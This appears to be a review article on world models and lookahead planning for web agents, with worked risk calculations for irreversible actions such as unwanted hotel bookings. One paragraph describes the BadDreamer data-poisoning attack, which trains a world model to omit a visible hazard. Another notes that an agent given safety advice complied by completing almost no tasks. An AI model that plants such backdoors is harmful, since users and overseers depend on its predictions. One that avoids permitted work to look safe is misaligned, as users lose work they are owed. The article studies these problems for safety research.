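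The improvement in success also depends on the model that makes the predictions. When Chen and colleagues tried other models, compliance on OS-Harm stayed at 92% or higher, but with one of them the success rate fell to 19%, three points below the unguarded agent. They found that smaller models without special training often classified reasonable exploration as serious risk. With their own small model, SafePred-8B, the agent reached 94% compliance and 23% success. However, they had trained SafePred-8B on larger models' answers about OS-Harm tasks, so this result may not carry over to other tasks.

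SafePred took about three times as long as the unguarded agent and used 86% more tokens. HarmonyGuard was just as slow but used fewer tokens.

The policies came from the papers that introduced the benchmarks, so SafePred had rules suited to the dangers in the test. The comparison is fair to the baselines that received the same policies. But a company that deploys such a guard would have to write its own rules, and it may not anticipate every danger.

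Another test suggests that prediction improved the detection of unsafe actions only slightly. Chen and colleagues had several guards label each step of recorded WASP runs as safe or unsafe. SafePred was right 90.6% of the time, HarmonyGuard 89.5% and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b 89.4%. But gpt-oss-safeguard-20b raised false alarms on only 2.5% of safe steps, compared with 4.5% for SafePred. WASP contains only immediate dangers, so a predictive guard has little chance to do better on it.

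The best test of long-term prediction is the 44 OS-Harm tasks that Chen and colleagues selected for their delayed risks, such as a file with the wrong permissions or code with a hidden security flaw. The unguarded agent already complied with the policies in 41 tasks, and with SafePred it complied in all 44. The agent also complied in all 44 when given general safety advice, but it completed only one, which shows that an agent can easily comply by getting nothing done.

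Chen and colleagues report a 35% success rate for SafePred on these 44 tasks, but that is its rate for all 100 tasks. Their other figures imply that it completed 11 of the 44 (25%), while the unguarded agent completed 10. Without long-term prediction, SafePred complied in 41 tasks and completed 10, the same as the unguarded agent. This fits their claim that long-term prediction matters, but the evidence is only three more compliant tasks and one more completed task.

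## How wrong predictions lead to irreversible mistakes

Simulating a purchase doesn't place an order, so an agent can discard any number of predicted purchases without affecting the user. But it then executes a real action based on predictions that may be wrong. If that action is irreversible, the agent can't correct the error when it discovers it on the next page.

In the hotel example, an agent looking for a refundable room could book the wrong one for any of four reasons:

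| Failure | What happens |
|---|---|
| A missing consequence | The world model predicts that "Reserve" opens a form, but the button completes the booking |
| Accumulated error | The agent simulates several pages ahead, and each prediction builds on mistakes in the previous one |
| Selection of an over-optimistic prediction | The agent compares several rates and picks one whose terms the world model has overrated |
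| Failure to use a correct prediction | The world model predicts a non-refundable booking, but the agent clicks anyway |

A more accurate world model would help with the first three failures but not the last. It is often hard to tell which one occurred. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) survey 163 works, mostly on robots, driving and reinforcement learning. They assign each failure to the earliest point where something relevant to safety went wrong. This requires a record of what the agent observed, what it predicted for each option, and what it chose and executed, but many studies record only the final outcome.

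### Consequences missing from the prediction

A world model can miss a consequence because the page doesn't show it or because the training data contained too few similar cases. The planner can also choose a harmful action even when the world model predicts the harm correctly. Wang and colleagues distinguish a hazard that the world model underestimates from one that the designer left out of the score, and better predictions can help only with the first.

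World models may well be worst at predicting rare irreversible outcomes, although this is an inference, not a measured result. Developers try not to cause such outcomes while collecting data, so the training data contains few examples of them. Tests of average accuracy are also unlikely to reveal the problem. If one click in 1,000 completes a purchase without warning, a model that never predicts such a purchase is still right about this for 99.9% of clicks.

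Good *calibration* on average, meaning that predicted probabilities match actual frequencies overall, can hide the same problem. Suppose a world model predicts a 1% risk of harm for each of 1,000 clicks, and ten of them do harm. The predictions are perfectly calibrated on average, but if all ten harmful clicks were among 20 clicks on one-click checkout pages, the risk on those pages was 50%.

Wang and colleagues recommend measuring calibration separately for each hazard, horizon and severity level. They found few experiments that measured both a model's confidence about hazardous actions and the risk of the plans chosen from its predictions. They also cite a study that found accurate one-step predictions don't necessarily lead to better control.

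The most direct remedy is to collect better data. One method in the survey, WAKER, collects more data in environments where it estimates that the world model's errors are large, which made the model more robust across environments. Another, ReSim, adds simulated bad driving, some of it hazardous, to recordings of expert drivers. ReSim needs a simulator that represents the hazards correctly, and developers are unlikely to simulate hazards they don't know exist, such as one-click checkouts.

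An attacker can also cause a world model to omit a consequence. In an attack called BadDreamer, the attacker inserts a rider into the first part of a training video but leaves the rider out of the part the model must predict. The model learns to omit a visible rider from its forecast. A developer who checks only whether each part looks realistic may miss the problem, because the fault is the mismatch between the two parts.

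### Errors that build up over several steps

When the planning horizon is longer than one step, the world model bases each prediction after the first on the one before it. If each prediction independently has a 90% chance of being right, all the predictions are right in 81% of two-step simulations and 73% of three-step simulations. Some errors don't affect the choice of action, but an error about which page the agent has reached can make all later predictions irrelevant.

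Gu and colleagues tested WebDreamer with horizons of 1, 2 and 3 on 100 tasks from live websites, using GPT-4o as the world model. WebDreamer did better than the reactive agent at every horizon, but its advantage was smaller at horizons of 2 and 3 than at 1.

The main problem was the actions that WebDreamer proposed during the simulation. To simulate a second step, a language model has to choose an action on a predicted page. It tended to choose actions that seemed useful for the task even when the predicted page didn't offer them. In the hotel example, the first prediction might describe a payment form with no choice of rates. The model might still simulate clicking "Free cancellation" and predict a refundable booking.

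The same thing can happen after every candidate action, so a bad first click appears to lead to success as easily as a good one. Gu and colleagues found that simulations starting from different actions became harder to tell apart because they all looked partly correct. The score then does little to help the agent choose.

Checking that each simulated action exists on the predicted page might reduce this problem, though WebDreamer describes predicted changes in words and may not mention every button. A short horizon avoids much of the problem and requires fewer predictions, but it misses delayed harm, such as programs that fail some time after an agent changes the system's Python version. SafePred skips the intermediate steps by predicting long-term results directly, but a distant result may be harder to predict in one step.

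A fixed horizon is also crude. A study cited by Wang and colleagues challenges the assumption that a world model is equally accurate everywhere. A planner could therefore simulate further ahead in familiar situations, but it would need a reliable way to tell them from unfamiliar ones.

### Why planners overrate the action they choose

Even if a world model's predictions are right on average, the prediction a planner acts on tends to be too optimistic. The planner picks the action with the highest score, and a score can be high because the action is good or because the model overestimates it.

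Suppose that *k* candidate actions all have the same true value *v*. The planner gives action *i* the score *v* + *e*i, where the errors *e*i are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation *s*. The average error of a given action is zero, but the planner chooses the action with the largest error. On average, it therefore overrates its choice by

E[max(*e*1, …, *e*k)].

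With two actions, the larger error equals the average of the two errors plus half the distance between them. The average has an expected value of zero. The difference between the errors is normal with standard deviation *s*√2, so the expected distance is 2*s*/√π. The expected larger error is half of that, *s*/√π, or about 0.56*s*.

With three actions, the distance between the largest and smallest errors is half the sum of the three pairwise distances, so it averages 3*s*/√π. Normal errors are symmetric around zero, so the largest error is on average as far above zero as the smallest is below it. The planner therefore overrates its choice by half that distance on average, which is 3*s*/(2√π), or about 0.85*s*.

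For more actions, the expected value can be calculated numerically:

| Candidate actions *k* | Average overrating of the chosen action |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56*s* |
| 3 | 0.85*s* |
| 5 | 1.16*s* |
| 10 | 1.54*s* |
| 20 | 1.87*s* |

If scores run from 0 to 1 and *s* is 0.2, the planner overrates its choice by about 0.17 with three candidates and 0.23 with five. This does no harm if the actions are equally good, but if they differ, the planner may choose a bad action with an uncertain outcome over a good one whose outcome it predicts accurately.

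Suppose an agent knows that opening a product page is worth 0.5. It also considers four ways to buy immediately, each with a true value of 0.3, and estimates each value with an independent error of standard deviation 0.2. Any one purchase has a 16% chance of scoring above 0.5, but there is a 50% chance that at least one of the four will. When that happens, the agent buys something when it should have looked at the page first. Comparing more candidates makes a mistake more likely here, although it is usually an advantage of model-based planning.

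Averaging several simulations, as WebDreamer does, can help a lot. With ten independent simulations of each purchase, the standard deviation falls to about 0.06 and the chance of choosing a purchase falls to about 0.3%. But averaging doesn't remove errors that all the simulations share. If the world model has never encountered this shop's one-click checkout, all ten simulations may wrongly predict a harmless form.

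An error that raises every candidate's score by the same amount doesn't affect the choice, so the normal model is only a guide to how large the selection effect might be in a real agent. Wang and colleagues describe the same effect and cite reinforcement learning studies that analyse planning beyond the available data, but their survey doesn't give a general figure for its size. They also point out that even if predictions are well calibrated on average, those for the selected plans may not be.

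### Ensembles and penalties for uncertainty

A planner can rely less on optimistic predictions if it can estimate how uncertain each one is. One way to estimate uncertainty is to train several world models separately (an *ensemble*) and measure how much their predictions differ. The models usually agree about familiar situations and disagree more often about unfamiliar ones.

The planner can then subtract a penalty:

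adjusted score = predicted score − λ*u*,

where *u* is the estimated uncertainty and λ determines how cautious the planner is. In the shopping example, with λ = 1 and *u* = 0.2 for each purchase, the chance that the agent buys too early falls from 50% to 9%.

The penalty also makes the agent miss good actions. Suppose the only uncertain purchase has a true value of 0.65, which makes it better than opening the page. The agent would choose it 77% of the time without the penalty but only 40% with it.

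The survey describes two methods that apply this idea to *offline* learning, where an agent learns from existing recordings without taking new actions. MOPO penalises simulated trajectories that the world model is uncertain about. MOReL changes the model so that uncertain transitions have pessimistic outcomes. Offline learning is attractive when real trials are dangerous, but the recordings don't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Wang and colleagues note that the results for these methods measure task performance, which doesn't by itself demonstrate safety.

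The methods also depend on good estimates of uncertainty. One study in the survey found that better calibration can improve planning and exploration. Another, on a method called COMBO, reported that unreliable estimates made performance worse in some settings. Models in an ensemble may also make the same errors if they learned from the same data, and the penalty is then small because their predictions match.

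An ensemble takes more compute to train and run than a single model. With five world models, three candidate actions and a horizon of 1, the planner needs 15 predictions per step instead of three. But single estimates can fail badly, as they did on the puck-pushing task in the Leave No Trace experiments.

The right response depends on the source of the uncertainty. If the agent doesn't know what a button does, it can read the site's help page or ask the user, much as the theoretical agents ask a mentor. If it doesn't know whether another guest will take the last room, more information may not help, and the agent needs a plan that works in either case. During exploration, ActSafe chooses informative actions but stays within a set of policies that it pessimistically judges to be safe. COPlanner penalises uncertainty when it plans but is optimistic when it explores the real environment. That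 optimism would be a poor choice if an unfamiliar button might place an order.

Too much pessimism can also keep an agent from collecting evidence that would reduce its uncertainty. And because the penalty depends on uncertainty rather than harm, it can miss a harmful action that the models predict correctly. If all five models correctly predict that "Buy now" places a non-refundable order, *u* is close to zero and the penalty almost disappears.

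### Safety constraints and SafeDreamer

A planner can treat harm separately by limiting it. In a *constrained Markov decision process*, the agent looks for a policy π that solves

maximise *J*r(π) subject to *J*c(π) ≤ *d*,

where *J*r is the expected total reward, *J*c the expected total safety cost, and *d* the highest acceptable cost. A booking agent might get a reward for completing a booking and a cost for making one that the user can't cancel.

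*SafeDreamer* (2023) presents a reinforcement learning agent that combines a world model with this kind of constraint. It uses a *Lagrangian multiplier*, a weight on the safety cost that the algorithm adjusts during training. Methods of this kind generally raise the weight when the cost exceeds a limit and lower it when the cost is well below that limit, so the designer sets the limit instead of the weight.

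SafeDreamer first collects data with a random policy. It then repeats the following steps:

1. Train the world model on recorded observations, actions, rewards and safety costs.
2. Simulate trajectories inside the world model.
3. Use the simulations to improve the estimates of future reward and cost, then update the policy and the multiplier.
4. Execute actions in the environment, record their actual rewards and costs, and add them to the data.

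The agent can therefore practise many actions in simulation, but it learns their safety costs from actions it has really taken, including random ones at the start. This is acceptable when those actions also take place in a simulator, where a crash does no harm. On a live booking site, some of the first costs it records could come from unwanted bookings.

According to Wang and colleagues, the evidence for SafeDreamer comes from simulation, and it is still unknown whether its results would carry over to other environments. They also cite research showing that agents can break their safety constraints while learning or exploring.

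A limit on the average cost also allows occasional irreversible mistakes. Suppose each unwanted non-refundable booking has a cost of 1 and the limit is 0.01 per task. An agent that makes such a booking in one task out of 100 meets the limit exactly, but it still makes about ten unwanted bookings over 1,000 tasks.

A stricter constraint could limit the probability of any serious harm, or the average harm across the worst few per cent of outcomes. Both require good estimates of rare outcomes, which the world model may predict least accurately. A planner can also look for actions that stay safe under every transition model in a chosen set. This doesn't require exact probabilities, but the set has to include the real environment, and the most thorough calculations can be too slow for large problems.

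A final check before execution can catch some of the remaining errors if it doesn't rely on the same prediction. Wang and colleagues warn that a safety filter can fail together with the planner if both use the same corrupted sensor data or internal state. A web agent has the same problem if one world model both recommends a click and approves it. A fixed label on the payment tool would be a more independent check, though it might interrupt the user more often.

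### Failing to use a correct prediction

None of these remedies helps if the agent ignores the prediction. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this, using nine image-reading models from the GPT, Llama and Qwen families. The four agent tasks were crossing a frozen lake without falling into a hole, finding a location in a 3D building, moving objects with a robot arm, and playing Sokoban. The models also answered questions from four sets of visual puzzles.

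For the agent tasks, the simulator was an exact clone of the environment in its current state, closer to a forked sandbox than to a learned world model. The agent could try an action in the clone and see the result, so a poorly learned world model can't explain its failures. Only the visual puzzles used a learned model, the video generator Wan2.1.

The researchers compared three modes of access to the simulator. The agent either wasn't told about it, was free to use it, or was instructed to use it before every real action. The table shows average success across the four agent tasks, and how often each model used the simulator at least once when use was optional.

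| Model | No simulator | Optional | Required | Tasks with optional use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27% | 22% | 4% | 27% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 36% | 30% | 18% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41% | 43% | 16% | 61% |
| GPT-5 | 47% | 48% | 38% | 21% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 35% | 27% | 23% | 100% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 42% | 38% | 27% | 66% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 20% | 20% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 40% | 34% | 24% | 53% |
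| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37% | 33% | 24% | 22% |

Six of the nine models did worse when they could choose to simulate, and all nine did worse when they had to. Qian and colleagues say that some agents simulated in fewer than 1% of cases, misused about 15% of simulations, and lost up to 5% in performance. Five models averaged below 1% use, but only on the visual puzzles. In the agent tasks, the largest average loss was 8 percentage points, for Llama-4-Maverick.

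The 15% figure is close to the share of agent tasks that a model solved without the simulator but failed with access to it, which averaged about 14% across models and tasks. Access turned failure into success in about 11%. Not all these changes came from misusing a simulation. In the 3D building, Qwen2.5-VL-72B used the simulator in only about one task in 300, yet its result changed in 31% of tasks, with almost equal numbers of gains and losses. The longer instructions or ordinary variation between runs must account for nearly all of these changes, and each model attempted each task only once per mode.

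A turn limit also partly explains the results when agents were required to use the simulator. Each task allowed 15 turns, and every simulation used one. GPT-4o-mini ran an average of 12.3 simulations per task, which left it about two turns for real actions. GPT-5 had about seven left, nearly as many as it took without a simulator, so the limit explains less of its nine-point fall.

Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the reasons for failure after checking 60 cases by hand, and its main reason matched theirs in 82% of them. Common problems in the agent tasks were repeating the same actions and replanning without making progress. Agents that ran more simulations succeeded less often, though harder tasks could lead to both more simulations and more failures.

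Some of the distrust of the simulator came from the instructions. The frozen lake prompt described the simulator as "predictive, not authoritative", although it was an exact clone of the environment. An agent that gave little weight to the simulation was therefore partly following its instructions. The warning would be sensible for an actual world model, but here it makes the test results harder to interpret.

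The average results also don't show GPT-5's encouraging gains in two games where mistakes can be permanent. Falling into a hole ends the frozen lake game, and a box pushed into a corner in Sokoban can't come out. With optional access, GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the lake and from 6% to 14% in Sokoban. The percentages imply only 64 games of each, so these gains amount to eight and five games. Of the nine models, four improved on the lake, four got worse and one stayed the same.

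The study doesn't show that model-based planning fails whenever the simulator is accurate. Its agent decides what to simulate and how to use the result, whereas WebDreamer follows a fixed procedure. With that procedure, the agent doesn't have to decide when to simulate, but the scoring model can still give a correct prediction the wrong score. The tests also cover only models from 2024 and 2025, and Qian and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because of the cost.

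They found that agents often used simulation to confirm one guess instead of looking for a better option. They suggest simulating several alternatives and comparing the results, which fits Chae and colleagues' finding that comparing candidates worked better than revising a single action. They also propose adding separate components to decide when to simulate, check the results and remember the goal, or training agents with rewards for useful simulations. They didn't test these proposals. The rewards would need careful design, because an agent rewarded for every simulation could learn to keep simulating instead of acting.

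## Speed, success and risk compared

Simulating an action takes time, and trying it in the real environment increases the number of actions the agent takes. Gu and colleagues measured both time and number of actions when they compared WebDreamer with a reactive agent and a tree-search agent on 233 tasks from VisualWebArena. All three agents ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so the differences between them are more informative today than their success rates.

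| | Reactive | Tree search | WebDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success, all tasks | 17.6% | 26.2% | 23.6% |
| Success, shopping tasks | 19.3% | 28.9% | 26.3% |
| Steps per shopping task | 4.5 | 11.4 | 4.5 |
| Time per shopping task | 88 s | 786 s | 179 s |

Another table in the same paper gives WebDreamer's overall success as 23.2%, a difference of one task. Tree search completed six or seven more tasks than WebDreamer, which could be due to chance. The difference in time is much clearer, with tree search taking over four times as long as WebDreamer on each of the benchmark's three sites, and about nine to twelve times as long as the reactive agent.

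The reactive agent took about 23 real actions per completed shopping task (steps divided by success rate), compared with about 39 for tree search and 17 for WebDreamer. The reactive agent was still the fastest, at about 8 minutes per completed task, compared with 11 for WebDreamer and 45 for tree search.

On live websites, the reactive agent completed 26 of 100 tasks from Online-Mind2Web and 21 of 104 from Mind2Web-Live, compared with 37 and 26 for WebDreamer. Gu and colleagues could not run tree search there because live websites cannot be reset.

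These results measure success and cost, not harm, so they don't show whether an agent placed an unwanted order along the way.

### Planning every step in advance

In March 2026, Shahnovsky and Dror published a comparison of a step-by-step agent with one that writes a full plan before it acts. They did not test tree search. The step-by-step agent averaged 15.0 steps per WebArena task, the full-plan agent 20.2, and a person 7.9.

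The full-plan agent struggled mainly because it had to plan for pages it hadn't seen. One task was to find the walking time from MIT to Harvard. A person looking at the map site noticed that it wasn't set to walking and changed the setting, but the agent's plan left this step out. On a booking site, the equivalent mistake would be to accept a preselected non-refundable rate. Overall, the step-by-step agent carried out 82% of the steps in the human reference routes, and the full-plan agent carried out 58%.

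The success rates that Shahnovsky and Dror report are less reliable. They give overall rates of 38.41% for the step-by-step agent and 36.29% for the full-plan agent, but they give neither agent more than 13% on any of the five types of site. An overall rate can't be higher than the highest rate that goes into it, so at least some of these figures must be wrong.

### Where benchmark scores stand in 2026

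Current agents do far better than any of these. Steel.dev, a company that provides browsers for AI agents, also tracks published scores. Its *WebArena* page lists a system built mainly on Gemini 3 Pro at 71.6%, compared with 14.41% for the benchmark's original GPT-4 agent and 78.24% for people. On VisualWebArena, Wizwand's *Visual Web Navigation on VWA-910* lists a best score of 58.3% from May 2026.

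Small differences between such scores mean little, because developers use different prompts, step limits and numbers of attempts. The test's scoring also contains errors. *WebArena Verified* presents an audit of all 812 tasks, with corrected evaluations that reduced false negatives (successes counted as failures) by about 11% for one agent. The new version also checks the website's stored data after tasks that are supposed to change it. Similar checks could detect changes the user didn't want.

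Scores on Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on live websites, vary even more. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* page lists 97.0% for an agent from the company Browser Use, 93.0% for GPT-5.4 and 90.53% for an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6. Browser Use and OpenAI reported their own scores and used different automatic judges. The developer of the third agent published the results of all 300 tasks.

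Princeton University's own tests gave much lower scores. Its *SeeAct* page lists a best result of 42.33%, with GPT-5. The models, the programs that run them and the judges all differ, so it isn't clear how much of the gap is due to better agents. According to Princeton's *Online Mind2Web* page, the team has stopped adding new models while it works on measuring reliability.

ClawBench comes closer to testing irreversible actions. Steel.dev's *ClawBench* page describes 153 tasks on 144 live platforms, including purchases, appointments and job applications. A program intercepts the final submission, so the agent works on the real site but the transaction doesn't go through. In the first results, from April 2026, the best of seven frontier models completed only 33.3% of the tasks. High scores on other benchmarks therefore don't establish that agents can reliably handle purchases and bookings.

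### Whether search still helps stronger models

A stronger model makes fewer mistakes for search to correct, but it may also be better at judging which branch is best. The evidence so far doesn't show which effect is larger.

Even with GPT-4o, ordinary tree search slightly lowered the success rate of the agent built by Dihan and colleagues. Their complete system did better than the version without search, but it generated an average of 31.3 actions per task, compared with 25.3.

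*Plan-MCTS* (2026) searches over short plans, such as "filter the results by price", and carries them out in the environment. With GPT-5-mini, a newer model, it completed 55.3% of WebArena's tasks, compared with 45.8% for the same kind of search over single actions. With a weaker model, Qwen3-VL-32B, the success rate rose by the same amount, from 29.3% to 38.8%. Searching over plans also took 28% fewer real actions. But the comparison has no GPT-5-mini agent without search, so it doesn't show whether search itself is worthwhile.

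Looking ahead with a world model produced smaller gains in *WebWorld* (2026), which presents a world model trained on more than a million web interactions. On MiniWob, a set of short web tasks, an agent without lookahead succeeded 64.3% of the time. Different combinations of world model, scoring model and search method changed that rate by −0.5 to +3.2 percentage points. Most of the changes were smaller than the baseline's standard error of 1.9 points.

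The largest gain came when GPT-5 rather than GPT-4o judged the predicted pages, which fits the idea that a stronger model can make better use of search. World models were more useful for generating training data. After training on simulated tasks, a small model's success rate on WebArena rose from 9.8% to 20.7%.

An agent can also consider more options without simulating or executing them. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026), Lee, Erdogan and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b propose up to 20 actions at each step and executed the most common one. On a smaller version of WebArena, success rose from 38.8% with one proposal to 43.2% with ten, then levelled off. On Online-Mind2Web, success fell from 22.6% with one proposal to 15.1% with 20. Lee and colleagues suspect that votes for the same action were split because the model worded it in different ways.

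Calling the model a second time to compare the proposals and pick one worked better on Online-Mind2Web, raising success from 20.2% to 27.4% with five proposals. However, the second call sometimes overruled a correct choice that nearly all the proposals shared, so Lee and colleagues recommend using it only when the proposals disagree. An agent could also use disagreement to decide when to run a simulation or ask the user, although the proposals may sometimes agree on a mistake.

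None of these studies compares a 2026 frontier model with and without search. Li and colleagues trained a search agent, TreeFlex, that beat its baselines, but they used models with only 4 and 9 billion parameters and leave open whether the result holds for stronger ones. Their search also needed more computation and time.

### An illustrative risk calculation

The step counts from the shopping tasks can be turned into a rough estimate of risk. Suppose that each real action has a 1% chance of irreversible harm, independently of the others. This figure is an assumption, chosen to make the comparison easy to follow. The chance of at least one harm in *n* actions is then

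1 − (1 − 0.01)^*n*.

For model-based planning, also suppose that the world model misses 30% of harmful actions and that the agent replaces every harmful action it detects with a harmless one. The risk per executed action is then 0.3%.

| Method | Real actions per task | Chance of harm per task | Tasks with harm per 100 completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactive | 4.5 | 4.4% | 23 |
| Tree search | 11.4 | 10.8% | 37 |
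| Model-based planning | 4.5 | 1.3% | 5 |

The last column divides the risk by the success rate on shopping tasks. This narrows the gap between tree search and the reactive agent, because tree search completes more tasks. If the reported steps leave out actions that the agent repeats when it backtracks, the real risk of tree search is higher than the table shows.

The advantage of model-based planning depends on how many harmful actions the world model misses:

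| Harmful actions missed | Chance of harm per task |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% |
| 30% | 1.3% |
| 50% | 2.2% |
| 70% | 3.1% |
| 90% | 4.0% |
| 100% | 4.4% |

An ordinary accuracy score doesn't measure this miss rate, because rare outcomes barely affect it. In tests reported in *WebWorld*, Claude Opus 4.1 and the largest WebWorld model both scored about 71% for the factual accuracy of their predictions, but the share of harmful actions they would miss isn't necessarily 29%. *WebWorld* also warns that its model tends to predict overly optimistic outcomes that suit the agent's action.

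The table is also based on the assumption that planning doesn't make the agent prefer harmful actions more often. It might, since "Buy now" can look like the quickest way to finish. If planning doubled the share of harmful actions among those the agent prefers, a world model that failed to flag half of them would leave the user no safer than with a reactive agent.

A check before each action can make tree search safer too. With 11.4 actions per task, the check would have to catch about 60% of harmful actions to lower the risk per task to the reactive agent's 4.4%. The search can also spend most of its trials on links and menus, where the risk per action is probably well below 1%.

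### When risks depend on each other

The risks of actions on the same website are unlikely to be independent. Suppose instead that one site in ten is dangerous, with a 10% chance of harm per action, and the other nine are safe. The average risk is still 1% per action, but the chance of at least one harm falls to 3.8% for the reactive agent and 7.0% for tree search. The harms are now concentrated in fewer tasks, so more of them happen to users who have already suffered one.

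The expected number of harms doesn't change, because it is always the number of actions times the average risk per action. That gives 45 harms per 1,000 tasks for the reactive agent and 114 for tree search. The expected number is the better measure if each harm costs the user the same amount, as an extra order might. The chance of at least one harm matters more if a single harm ruins everything, as deleting the only copy of a database might.

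The world model's mistakes may also be concentrated on certain sites. A miss rate of 30% could mean that it detects every harmful action on 70% of sites and none on the rest. The average risk per task across all sites is still 1.3%, but a user who always shops on a site where the model detects none faces the full 4.4%.

### Searching a faithful copy

A tree search in a faithful copy of the environment can beat all three methods. If the copy reproduces every consequence and the agent recognises every harmful one, the agent can reject any harmful sequence of actions before acting on the real system, so the remaining risk is zero as long as a safe sequence exists.

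An imperfect copy can be safer than a world model. Suppose the copy fails to reproduce 5% of harmful consequences, and the agent overlooks 10% of those it does reproduce. The agent then misses 14.5% of harmful actions. With 4.5 actions on the real system, the chance of harm is about 0.7%, roughly half the risk with the world model above.

The agent may also keep tree search's higher success rate, though the search takes as long as before and the agent has to repeat the chosen actions afterwards. A copy is therefore the best choice wherever the agent can make one easily.

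### When a real trial is worth the risk

If the agent can't make a copy, it may still be right to try an action for real, as long as the trial improves its later choice enough to justify the risk.

Let *G* be the expected gain from the information if the trial does no harm. It is the expected value of the agent's best choice after it sees the result, minus the value of the choice it would make without the trial. If no possible result would change the agent's choice, *G* is zero and the trial isn't worth any risk. Let *p* be the probability that the trial does irreversible harm, and *L* the loss if it does. The trial is worth taking if

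(1 − *p*) × *G* > *p* × *L*.

The left side is the value of what the trial teaches, and the right side is the probability of harm times the loss. Solving for *p* gives

*p* < *G* / (*G* + *L*).

For example, suppose the agent has found a refundable room for €130. Another site offers one for €100 but shows the cancellation terms only after a click on "Reserve". There is a 60% chance that this room is also refundable, which would save the user €30, so *G* is 0.6 × €30 = €18. But the click might immediately book the room on terms the user can't accept, losing €100. The trial is worth taking only if the chance of such a booking is below 18/118, or about 15%. For a €1,000 holiday with the same possible saving, the limit would be 1.8%.

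A trial is worth less if the agent can get most of the same information safely. If a simulation or the site's help page would provide 80% of the gain, the click adds only €3.60, and the limit for the €100 room falls from 15% to about 3.5%. A better world model therefore reduces both the number of bad trials and the number of trials worth making.

A trial is worth more if many users can benefit from the result. If 1,000 users would each gain €18 from knowing what the button does, the total gain is €18,000, while a bad trial still costs €100. A developer could reasonably test the button once with a company account and share the result with every agent. It makes much less sense for 1,000 agents to try the button separately, each at its own user's expense.

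### The value of keeping options open

Besides causing an immediate loss, an irreversible action prevents the agent from responding to anything it learns later. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area when the benefits are uncertain and the area can't be restored. They showed that if better information will arrive later, a decision based only on today's expected benefits favours development too much. Leaving the area alone has an additional value, which they called *quasi-option value*, because it preserves the choice until more is known. This holds even for someone who doesn't mind risk.

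The hotel example has the same structure. Suppose a non-refundable room costs €100, a refundable one costs €120, and there is a 25% chance that the user will have to cancel the trip. An agent that compares only the prices would choose the non-refundable room to save €20. But the user pays for the refundable room only if the trip goes ahead, so its expected cost is 0.75 × €120 = €90. The right to cancel adds €20 to the price but saves €30 on average. The non-refundable room would be the better choice if the risk of cancellation were below one in six.

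Arrow and Fisher's argument for waiting assumes that information arrives in the meantime. When an agent can learn what a button does only by pressing it, it learns nothing by waiting, and the inequality above applies instead. If the agent could find out by asking the user or reading the terms, it would be closer to the case Arrow and Fisher describe and would have good reason to wait.

### Delay as a risk of its own

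An agent can lose options while it waits if its environment keeps changing. In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested agents in three games that continue while the agent thinks. The agents had to cross a busy road, steer a snake towards apples, and cook with a partner. If an agent took too long, the game carried out a default action, such as continuing in the same direction.

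Wen and colleagues compared a "reactive" agent, which answered within each time step, with a "planning" agent, which reasoned for as long as it needed and then carried out a plan. The planning agent did not use a separate world model. As the games sped up, its average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one snake game, it steered the snake into a wall because the snake had moved while the agent was reasoning. The reactive agent coped with the speed, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

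The AgileThinker agent runs a fast model and a slow one in parallel, and the fast model reads the slow one's unfinished reasoning. It still scored 0.58 at the highest speed and 0.50 at the highest difficulty.

In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026) found that training mattered more than this arrangement. They used a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B, in versions of Snake and Frogger. An agent trained in games that waited for it to move lost at least 97% of its reward under high time pressure. AgileThinker, built from that agent, lost 60% on familiar tasks and 52% on an unfamiliar one.

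Their own agent trained in games that kept running while it reasoned. It received new observations mid-reasoning and faced gradually increasing time pressure. It lost only 18% on familiar tasks and 31% on unfamiliar ones, and even at the highest speed it scored at least as well as an agent that didn't reason at all. So an agent doesn't have to give up reasoning to act in time, although a game of Snake changes much faster than most websites.

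A booking site can also change while an agent deliberates. Suppose other guests would take the last refundable room after an hour on average, and are equally likely to do so at any moment. With the times from the shopping tasks, the chance of losing the room is 2.4% for the reactive agent, 4.9% for WebDreamer and 19.6% for tree search. If losing the room were as bad as an irreversible mistake, adding the earlier risk of such a mistake would give totals of about 6.8% for the reactive agent and 6.2% for WebDreamer. If a mistaken booking is much worse than a missed one, WebDreamer is clearly better. Faster models would shorten all three times, which would reduce the added risk of losing the room during careful planning.

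Asking the user can take longer than any of these methods. If the user replies after an hour, there is a 63% chance that the room has gone. The agent can reduce this risk by asking about cancellation terms and the budget before it starts. If cancellation is free, it can also book the room immediately and keep comparing offers until the cancellation deadline, as long as it cancels the room if it finds a better one.
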